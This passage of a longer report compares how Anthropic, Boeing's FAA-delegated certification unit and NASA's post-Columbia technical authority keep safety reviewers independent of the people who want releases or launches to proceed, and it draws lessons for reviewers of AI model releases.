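In early April 2026, before it knew about any of the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

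Much of this work suited product engineers, who closed off old infrastructure, limited who could reach the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and blocked outgoing network traffic by default. Someone who built a service probably knows better than a newly hired security specialist what will break when it loses its internet connection. Judging whether a model's behaviour is dangerous takes different skills, which engineers would not learn from a few months on security.

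Newcomers also need supervision from people who are already busy. If 15 security specialists each supervised ten of the engineers and spent three hours a week on each one's work, each specialist would spend 30 hours a week supervising. Anthropic has not explained who managed the engineers during the move or who decided that a team had met its criteria. An engineer and the product manager she expects to rejoin by June both have some reason to want the work finished quickly. Written criteria limit this pressure if the security staff decide whether a team has met them.

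Anthropic admits that the effort missed outside evaluations. The company was blocking outgoing traffic on its own computers while a partner's test environment remained open to the internet. Anthropic had people who knew how to cut off that access, but apparently nobody had made them responsible for the partner's environment. Moving more engineers would not have fixed this unless somebody had also asked where Claude was running outside the company.

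### One officer with a stake in the release

A single officer has clear advantages in the case of the failed test. The engineer knows who must approve the release, and the officer can refuse that afternoon without waiting for a committee. If the release goes wrong, he cannot claim he thought another department had checked it. Kaplan should also understand the evidence, and product managers would find it hard to ignore him because he is a co-founder. Formally, he has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

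Kaplan's incentives are weaker. As chief science officer, he has a professional interest in the success of the models he is asked to hold back, and as a co-founder he presumably owns shares. Anthropic is preparing to sell stock to the public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. These interests could affect how he interprets an ambiguous test, even if he is honest.

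Executives with such a stake can still choose caution. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. The pause applies to releases, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Because the decision was voluntary, it is better evidence of Amodei's judgement that month than of what would happen if the officer wanted to stop a release and the chief executive did not.

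Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest and still keep the speed of having a single officer. The board could appoint the officer and require its consent for any dismissal, as the committee at Meta does for compliance officers. Complaints could go first to someone who neither approves releases nor reports to those who do. If the chief executive and the officer disagreed, the release could wait until the board's safety committee had heard both. The hardest change would be giving the post to someone with no stake in the models, because few people outside the research leadership know enough to judge them, and an outsider would have less standing when refusing to approve a release.

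## Boeing: employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer rules on models that his company wants to sell. More than 1,000 Boeing employees have a similar conflict of interest, but they act on behalf of the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets them judge whether Boeing's aircraft meet FAA standards, while Boeing pays and manages them. After two fatal crashes, Boeing changed who these employees report to, and an expert panel later examined how well the change had worked.

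### Working for Boeing, deciding for the FAA

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for the design of a new aircraft, and every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA delegates much of this work because it doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, and because a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than outsiders do. It does so through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme it set up in 2005. An authorised company forms a unit of employees who inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs for the FAA. Boeing has had this authority since 2009.

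Suppose Boeing has to prove that a new wiring layout will not overheat. Its design engineers run the tests and write the report, and a member of the unit decides whether the evidence meets the FAA's standard. When she makes that decision, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority to do the job and must prevent her other duties and other people from interfering with it.

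The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for its own staff. It delegated far more than that, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes. In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

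By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. According to the committee, they showed that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. In the settlement, Boeing agreed that the holders of the top two posts in its ODA programme "will not advocate" for the company, even though the rules already required independence.

In a later penalty case, the FAA alleged that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA management posts. It also alleged that between September 2018 and May 2019, Boeing managers outside the programme interfered with or unduly pressured unit members. The pay of an engineer who approved designs for the FAA could therefore depend on someone whose main job was to get the aircraft finished.

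### The survey of November 2016

Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure in November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the 737 MAX, and more than 520 responded. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the authorised representatives (the members who made decisions for the FAA) who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of those had perceived it more than once.

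The 39% holds only for those who responded, although the committee's list of findings applies it to Boeing's representatives in general. If all 520 participants were representatives, about 200 of them reported pressure. If the unit had 1,000 members, roughly its later size, the share of the whole unit could have been anywhere from 20% to 68%, depending on what the others would have answered. The question was about perceived pressure, so the results do not show how often anyone gave in. The survey covered Boeing's commercial aircraft generally, so it does not measure pressure on the 737 MAX alone.

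In a letter to colleagues, the committee chairs, DeFazio and Larsen (2019), wrote that 29% of survey respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Yet 97% understood how to report it. When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39%, he cited the 97%. But training in how to use a reporting channel does little for people who already know how to use it but fear the consequences.

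Respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedule pressure and the confusion of having two roles. A Wall Street Journal report copied to a pilots' forum, *From WSJ*, quotes a warning from Boeing's presentation of the results that "conflict can occur" when employees develop a technical proposal and then have to approve it. Giving these employees a new manager would not remove that conflict, because they would still be reviewing their own work.

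### What unit members knew about the 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down, called MCAS, relied on a single sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, others questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately.

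The committee concluded that Boeing's representatives were "impaired from acting independently of the company". It also found several cases in which representatives knew important safety information and did not pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the same matters inside Boeing, though they were authorized to make decisions on the FAA's behalf. A duty to tell the FAA about any unresolved safety concern would have removed the choice of whether to report it, and made it easier for a representative to explain to her manager why she had gone to the regulator.

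Democratic staff wrote the committee's report in harsh language, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the representatives may have applied the standards correctly and still approved a dangerous aircraft, because the standards did not cover the danger.

Some of the pressure came from the regulator. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, once over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of FAA staff, 54% of respondents in the department that certifies aircraft thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. A unit member who refuses an approval needs to be confident that the FAA will support her. Otherwise, the company can appeal to someone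 higher up.

### A separate reporting line

In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of the ODA programme from its design engineers and business units. Unit members were to report to managers within the authorised organisation. That organisation is part of the office of the chief aerospace safety officer, a post Boeing created the same year. The officer reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.

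The separation is incomplete, because since 2019 all Boeing's engineers have also reported up to the chief engineer. The designers and the people who check their designs therefore share a superior, much as research and safety do at OpenAI. After losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA went further and created a technical authority separate from its projects. Still, Boeing's chief engineer is well above the managers of any particular aircraft, and the business units that build and sell the aircraft are outside this reporting chain.

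Congress ordered a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and elsewhere to examine the new arrangement. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, is the best evidence on what the change achieved. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but still left some, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking".

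The panel also found that part of the change had not taken effect. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The procedures that the panel reviewed still described the old structure more than two years after Boeing had announced the new one. Someone who looked only at the organisation chart would have missed this, but the engineers could describe it in an interview.

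Separation also caused problems. Some employees had become reluctant to talk to unit members about compliance at all, and some interviewees said that others mistook heated discussion for interference. The panel thought that poor sharing of information during design might be hampering the engineering. It wanted Boeing to make clear that unit members could advise designers and help them prepare their evidence without undue influence on either side. People who argue for keeping safety staff close to engineering predict such problems, and Boeing's experience partly supports them.

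The new reporting line also did not solve the problem of competence. The unit had enough people, but experienced engineers had left or retired during the pandemic, and the remaining experts were so busy with approvals that they had less time to train others. Members at sites far from Boeing's main factories felt isolated.

The panel's evidence on pressure is mostly qualitative. The panel did not count how many unit members had suffered retaliation, so it is impossible to say how much the restructuring has reduced the problem since 2016. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the unit worked, but Boeing supplied none.

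### Pay and ranking as pressure

Pressure on a reviewer through pay and ranking is harder to challenge than a threat to fire her, which she could testify to. Suppose a unit member refuses to approve a wiring change, and the refusal delays a test flight by a week. Nobody criticizes her at the time, but six months later a supervisor who remembers the delay ranks her 18th out of 20 engineers for that year's pay rises. When orders fall, the company puts the bottom three on furlough, a temporary layoff. She can't prove a connection, because somebody had to be 18th and the supervisor may sincerely find her difficult to work with.

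The other 19 engineers may conclude that she was punished, whether or not the supervisor meant to punish her. Even with no manager involved, the next one who is unsure about a wiring change may ask for one more test report instead of refusing, or decide that the evidence is good enough.

Unit members also told the panel about milder forms: limited career growth, changes in how their leaders behaved towards them, and new assignments they had not asked for. The panel was concerned that each engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, helped carry out the yearly audit of how well she did her work for the FAA. A supervisor who disliked a refusal could criticise it as poor work and use that criticism when setting the engineer's salary. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the ODA programme from these audits.

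Boeing could check its own records for retaliation. The certifying unit has over 1,000 members, enough to compare the later pay, ranking and assignments of members who refused approvals with those of colleagues in similar jobs who did not. If 100 members refused an approval in a given year and 20 of them were later ranked in the bottom tenth, when about 10 would be expected, the company would have reason to investigate without first proving any supervisor's motive.

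Executives' incentives to prioritize safety were also weak. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual incentive award in 2022. Losing all of that portion would barely affect an executive's pay, while missing financial targets could reduce it far more. In 2020 the board gave itself the right to reclaim incentive pay from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety, but that would apply only after something had gone badly wrong.

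### Getting a concern to the top

On 9 June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, wrote to Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. Pierson said that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established processes, and he recommended halting production temporarily. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first, but it took Pierson more than five weeks to get a meeting. According to Pierson, when he said that the military would stop in such circumstances, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

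Boeing went on increasing production. Pierson retired early that August, and after the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg, and later to the board. There is no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. But his case shows that escalation can fail even when a concern reaches the decision-maker in few steps. It failed at the decision because the man with the power to stop the line had a delivery target, and no rule required him to explain his refusal to anyone else.

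In 2019, Boeing made reforms that let more people see such concerns. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of design, production and operation. A new product safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and this committee. Boeing also moved all engineers under the chief engineer, so that their reporting line did not pass through the head of an aircraft programme. That change would have helped Pierson less, because he worked in production.

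Boeing also launched Speak Up, an internal website where employees can report safety concerns confidentially and unit members can report undue pressure. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for unit members with concerns about their work. On paper, an engineer could now take a concern to at least four places: her manager, Speak Up, the ombudsperson and the FAA.

The FAA's expert panel found that employees did not know which reporting system to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not establish that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and managers did not consistently enter them into Boeing's safety management system, the company-wide process for tracking risks. A good manager might fix a problem the same day, but if three teams each told their own manager about the same faulty part,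 Boeing might not notice that the reports were related.

The managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate formal safety reports, including complaints from within their own reporting line. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report. It recommended a more autonomous investigation process, a record of concerns raised informally with managers, and prompt updates to the person who made the report. Prompt updates take little effort and are probably underrated, because an employee who hears nothing is likely to assume that nobody read her report.

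In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, and committed to tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The penalty of 2025 and the return of authority

By then a new case of pressure had already occurred. On 12 September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed penalties for violations that occurred from September 2023 to February 2024, well after the new reporting line took effect. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the ODA programme pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

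The reporting line could not have prevented this, because the person applying the pressure was not the member's manager. Anyone responsible for a delivery can approach a member directly. The aircraft's protection at that point was the member's willingness to refuse, and perhaps the knowledge that the pressure itself broke the rules. The FAA did not disclose in its announcement whether the member eventually signed.

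The proposed fines totaled $3,139,319, the legal maximum, and also covered hundreds of quality violations, some related to a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing paid in full in January 2026. Neither side announced the payment, which became public only when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters in September (BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate inquiry into the Alaska Airlines accident, said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business (Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* ["Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for safety failures"], 2026). He has a point, since Boeing made that much gross profit in under an hour and a half in 2018, its best year.

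The FAA can do Boeing more financial harm through its power over certificates, because a company that cannot deliver aircraft loses far more than $3 million. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and issued them itself. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, a cap that lasted until October 2025.

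The FAA has since returned this authority in stages. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. In September 2025, the month it proposed the penalties, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for all aircraft of both types from 20 July. The decision covers only the certificate for each finished aircraft, the last step of production, and does not address how much of the approval of new designs the FAA should delegate.

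The alternating weeks were a rough experiment. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality whether Boeing's staff or its own issued the certificates. This is good evidence that Boeing's unit does routine work about as well as the regulator, but weaker evidence about pressure, which is most likely to affect a few decisions when a delivery is late. If Boeing's staff had certified 150 aircraft in that time, and pressure had led them to pass one unfit aircraft in every 300, there would have been a 61% chance that none of the 150 was affected. Boeing's managers also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a strong reason not to pressure the unit.

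### What AI companies could copy

An AI company could apply several of these lessons. It could let only safety managers decide the pay and ranking of the reviewers who judge test results, and keep product and research managers out of the reviewers' performance evaluations. It could forbid anyone outside the review team from asking a reviewer to change a finding, and require a record of every attempt. It could survey reviewers about pressure every year and give the results to the board. None of this needs a new law, but without a regulator the company would have to enforce the rules against its own executives.

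An AI laboratory with 12 people reviewing its models has too few to look for retaliation in pay statistics, and a manager could probably guess who wrote what in an anonymous survey. Many AI employees also own shares in their company, so a delayed release might cost a reviewer money even if none of her managers mind the delay.

The biggest difference is in the standards. The unit member who refused to sign off the 737 MAX could name requirements that the aircraft did not meet. A reviewer of an AI model more often has to argue that the tests were too easy or the results too poor, and an executive can disagree without breaking any rule. Written limits, like the one in the invented case, would help the reviewer. But MCAS shows the risk of relying on them too much, so the reviewer also needs the right to refuse approval because of a danger that no standard covers.

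She would also have less time. Boeing's representatives worked on the 737 MAX for years before its certification in 2017, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

Finally, Boeing's unit members can appeal to a regulator that can withhold approval. An American AI company has needed no government certificate to release a model, so its reviewers can appeal only to people inside the company or to outsiders without that power. If a government introduced such certificates and let companies' own employees issue them, it would still need its own specialists. The FAA could take the work away from Boeing in 2019, and compare its inspectors' results with Boeing's before giving the work back, because those inspectors were able to do the work themselves.

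## NASA: a separate technical authority after the Columbia accident

The FAA can overrule Boeing, but NASA decides for itself whether a spacecraft is safe enough for its astronauts, so most of the checks on its project managers have to come from inside the agency. NASA rebuilt those checks after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. On re-entry, hot air got in through the damage and melted the wing's structure.

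NASA's engineers knew the day after launch that foam had struck the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces day by day what happened to their concern, and gives NASA's organisation and the foam equal weight as causes of the accident.

### Three requests for pictures of the wing

On 17 January, analysts reviewing film of the launch saw a debris strike larger than any before it, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for help from the military, which could photograph Columbia in orbit. NASA and its contractors also formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage, with Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, as one of its two leaders.

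The team agreed on 21 January that it could not make a reliable estimate without pictures, and two more requests for them followed. A manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, telephoned Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration at NASA. Rocha emailed his own superiors in the engineering directorate of the Johnson Space Center, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Such requests normally went to the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight. Rocha's team avoided that route because those managers had shown little interest in its work and its members felt more comfortable with their own chain of command. As a result, shuttle managers thought the request reflected what engineers wanted rather than what the flight needed.

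By the next morning, Hale and Austin had both contacted the Defense Department outside the official channel. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. Ham asked four managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no. She did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham was concerned that turning Columbia towards the cameras would interrupt the science experiments, and she thought nothing could be done about any damage. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures would be. Ham says in Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) that she never received a formal request for pictures. That fits the investigators' account, in which two requests were informal and the third went up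 a different chain.

Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although Ham had been responding mainly to Hale's and Austin's calls. A contractor manager had told the team's other leader that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". The engineers could not say what would count as one, and they could not prove they needed the pictures without having them. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to try another route, but Rocha declined because the same managers would have had to agree.

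### What the mission managers understood

The managers knew of the danger. On 22 January, shortly after the cancellation, Ham asked by email whether foam was too light ever to threaten a shuttle. Austin answered "NO", in capitals. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer the managers trusted on heat-resistant tiles, replied that a large enough piece could cause a hole to burn through the shuttle's skin, but that he expected only a few damaged tiles this time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers had identified the right question, whether this piece had struck hard enough to endanger the shuttle, but then did little to get it answered.

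Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, where the fatal damage was, and nobody checked the limits of his knowledge. The managers also had a reason to welcome his view, because a serious unsolved foam problem would have delayed the next launch under NASA's rules. That launch was about a month away, and Ham was due to help run it. She had already called the earlier case for flying after a foam loss "lousy".

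The engineers made mistakes too. Their software for predicting damage had been tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. The software predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted that result because the software had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced group in California.

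On 24 January the engineers therefore reported that their limited analysis showed no threat to the flight, and they stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised their work to the Mission Management Team without their charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham restated the conclusion as a matter of replacing tiles after landing, and nobody asked a technical question. The minutes did not mention the strike. The engineers' conclusion reached senior managers almost unchanged, but their doubts about it got less emphasis at each step. The earlier arithmetic would miss this kind of loss because it counts only the warnings that get through.

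### Safety staff who depended on the programme

NASA safety staff attended these meetings, but the investigators call them "present but passive". When a headquarters safety manager asked Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, about pictures, O'Connor left the decision to the shuttle managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes this passivity mainly to the organisation's structure. The shuttle programme bought safety work from NASA's centres out of its own budget, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and ran a pre-launch review that covered his own activities. At the Kennedy Space Center, safety staff belonged to the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch.

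NASA set up its headquarters safety office after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The office had formal power because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it could not do its own detailed analysis. So its staff had to either approve the programme's work without much examination or argue against people who nearly always had more information. By the bank regulators' criteria, the office had some formal influence but lacked the competence and incentives to use it.

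Budget decisions can affect safety work without any manager intending it. Suppose a programme pays for 40 safety engineers and then has to cut its costs by a tenth. Its manager might cut four of them even if nothing they found had annoyed him. The remaining 36 know that he decides how many of them he needs next year. They also have less time to repeat the programme's calculations, so they depend more on what its engineers tell them.

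### Who owns the requirement

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority because they did not think a larger safety department would be enough. The authority would be responsible for technical requirements and for all waivers, which are permissions to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* adds that the authority was to identify, analyse and control hazards throughout the life of the shuttle.

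Waivers had become routine. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, were flying under waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A programme manager who can waive requirements can reduce safety a little at a time, even with a good reason for each waiver.

In the invented case of the AI agent, the engineer's manager could record the failures as a known issue because nobody else controlled the company's limit. If a technical authority controlled the limit, the manager would have to ask it for a waiver, and the release would wait for the answer without the engineer having to persuade anyone to stop it.

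The investigators took this idea from the US Navy. In its submarine safety programme, project managers can relax a requirement only if the organisation that owns it and another that verifies compliance both agree. The Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

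These comparisons support the recommendation but do not prove it. The investigators chose organisations with good records, so they had less chance of finding one that failed despite having a separate authority. The Air Force may also have bought more proven rockets than commercial customers did, or paid more for preparation. The Navy had many other good practices, including long terms for its reactor director and seminars on the Challenger accident.

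### What NASA built

NASA reorganised its governance in 2005. According to NASA (2013), both its technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions go back to the Columbia investigation. The agency applied technical authority to all its space flight projects, not only the shuttle, and created three authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The rules appeared in a revision of its project management requirements that took effect on 6 March 2007 (NASA, 2007).

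The people who hold this authority have a chain of command and funding separate from the project they check, so a project manager who dislikes their conclusions cannot respond by paying for less of their time. The drawback is that a project in sudden trouble cannot simply pay for more reviewers. Separate funding also protects reviewers only from the project, not from NASA's leaders, who still divide up the agency's money and want the projects to succeed too.

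NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, describes the authority as a means of "independent oversight" of projects. This is a more modest description than the investigators used. They had praised the Navy's reactor programme for not leaving safety to an organisation that only had oversight. The difference matters most when a manager wants a waiver, because a reviewer who owns the requirement can refuse the waiver instead of only objecting to it.

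In 2020, NASA renamed the "dissenting opinion" a "formal dissent" and updated the procedure. It then clarified parts of the technical authority in 2023, according to the list of changes in its governance handbook, *NPD 1000.0C* (2023).

### One disagreement, level by level

The dissent procedure is for serious disagreements. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides from the procedure's early years, excludes cases where someone thinks, "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The dissenter needs a sound reason, must judge the matter important enough for higher managers to review, and must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent, since showing displeasure in a meeting does not start the process.

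If Rocha could have used the procedure on 22 January 2003, when he wrote the email he didn't send, he would have had to put his name to the dissent and ask for a decision. He had a sound reason to dissent, because without pictures his team's estimates ranged from minor damage to what he called "horrible".

A briefing from NASA's chief engineer says that the two sides of a dispute present their views together to the next level of management, and that the dispute must be reported at least two levels above the original decision. Under these steps, Rocha and Ham would have gone to Ham's boss, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager. An engineering authority at the same level could also have heard the case. The deputy associate administrator above Dittemore would have learned of the dispute whatever Dittemore decided. The joint presentation alone might have been enough, because Ham would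 have found out who wanted the pictures and why.

If Dittemore had sided with Ham, Rocha could have appealed to the deputy, then to William Readdy, the associate administrator for space flight, and finally to NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe. If each of these four officials had taken two days to decide, O'Keefe would have ruled on 30 January, two days before the landing. That would have left little time to take pictures and act on them, so an appeal during a flight has to be decided within hours.

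Readdy did hear about the military's offer, on 29 January. The Mission Management Team had already concluded that the flight was safe, so he accepted the offer only as a low priority, and nobody took any pictures. Informing a senior manager achieves little if he hears only the conclusion that the dissenter disputes. A joint presentation would have given Readdy both sides.

Rocha might also have dropped his dissent. By 26 January, after talking to Boeing's analysts, he accepted that there was no threat to the flight. The next day he and other engineers confirmed this to a manager, although most of them still wanted pictures. Some of the team told investigators they had feared ridicule for raising contrary views, and a right to appeal would not have removed that fear.

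A right of appeal does not give a dissenter the authority to stop work. Columbia was already in orbit, so its flight could not wait for a ruling. Before a launch, a technical authority that owns the requirement can hold the countdown, because the launch needs a waiver from that authority. Delay then hurts the programme rather than the dissenter. The right of appeal and the separate technical authority work better together than either would alone.

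### Starliner: the system under test

On 5 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took off with two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on its first flight with a crew. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and Wilmore briefly lost full control. Charlie Precourt of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, recalls in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that without some recovery the crew might have been unable to dock or return safely. The crew and controllers recovered the thrusters and docked. NASA then tested thrusters on the ground, decided not to fly the astronauts home on Starliner, and brought it back empty in September. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

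That decision counts in NASA's favour. The agency put the crew first, even though doing so embarrassed Boeing and set back NASA's own aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts. But the decision did not test the dissent procedure under a tight deadline, because the astronauts could wait at the station while engineers gathered evidence. The capsule's flight lasted 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14.

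An investigation that NASA published on 19 February 2026 was far more critical of how the agency had got there. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in the announcement that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Twenty months after the flight, he reclassified it as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. He said NASA should have done this at once and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule (ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026)). The damage had cost about $200 million, 100 times the threshold for the category.

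Isaacman wrote in a letter to staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). He also wrote that NASA's hands-off way of buying Starliner had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and had changed its culture in line with the findings.

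Isaacman had interests that could have biased his account. He took office in December 2025, so the mistakes he described were his predecessors', and he had flown twice on a capsule built by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. He was also campaigning to bring more engineering work back inside NASA, which the findings support. But NASA commissioned the investigation before he arrived, and the investigators finished their report in November 2025.

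If the findings are right, they point to two limits of a technical authority. Separate funding protects a reviewer from a project manager, but getting a second provider was agency-wide policy, supported by people senior to both chains of command. A reviewer with her own budget also still can't judge a design that the contractor knows much better than she does. The shuttle's safety staff had the same problem in 2003.

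The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's judgement also shifted. Its *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) commended NASA's handling of Starliner, as Tribou wrote at the time in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel later said that NASA should have taken the incident more seriously. The two views may concern different decisions, since NASA could have been right to bring the capsule back empty and wrong to avoid calling the flight a mishap. Still, an outside panel that meets quarterly and relies partly on briefings from management can miss what a dedicated investigation finds.

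In its 2025 report, published six days after the Starliner findings, the panel listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, along with the loss of experienced staff, the way NASA buys spacecraft, and unstable budgets. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026) says the panel urged NASA to strengthen its oversight as it moves from owning spacecraft to using ones that companies provide. In June 2026, Starliner's next flight, which was to carry no crew, was possibly still a year away (Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*).

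### Objections to a separate authority

People who work apart from a project may lose touch with it. To counter this, the Navy's reactor programme regularly moves headquarters staff into field posts and gives its technical authority real engineering work. Such measures cost money and depend on access to the design. NASA gave up part of that access when it chose to buy the Starliner capsule with little involvement in its development.

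A separate authority can also slow the work. At three engineer-days per waiver, ten engineers would have needed more than four years to review the shuttle's 3,233 waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself warned that extra layers of protection add complexity, which can cause new failures. The authority could start with the waivers that matter most, provided that somebody chooses them on technical grounds. Avoiding a delay can also do more harm than the delay would have. Ham saved the crew some hours of disruption by cancelling the pictures, but her team gave up its best chance of learning how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

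A third worry is that project managers will come to think of safety as another department's job. Something like this happened on Columbia even though NASA had no separate technical authority then. After the accident, shuttle managers said that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to raise it, and the investigators answered that managers had perhaps a greater duty to create ways for them to do so. The Navy addresses this worry by keeping the fleet responsible for running its reactors every day, within limits that an independent organisation sets. NASA could do the same with waivers by requiring the project manager to sign for each risk he wants to take and give his reasons before the technical authority decides whether to allow it.

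## Car safety, banking and internal audit: rules for reviewers inside a company

NASA gave its reviewers their own chain of command for every space flight project. A company with fewer specialists has to decide how much separation each piece of work needs, and three professions have written rules that help. Car makers require more independence from reviewers when a failure would be more dangerous. Bank supervisors describe what a reviewer needs to change a decision. Internal auditors specify whom the head of audit reports to.

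### Four grades of independence

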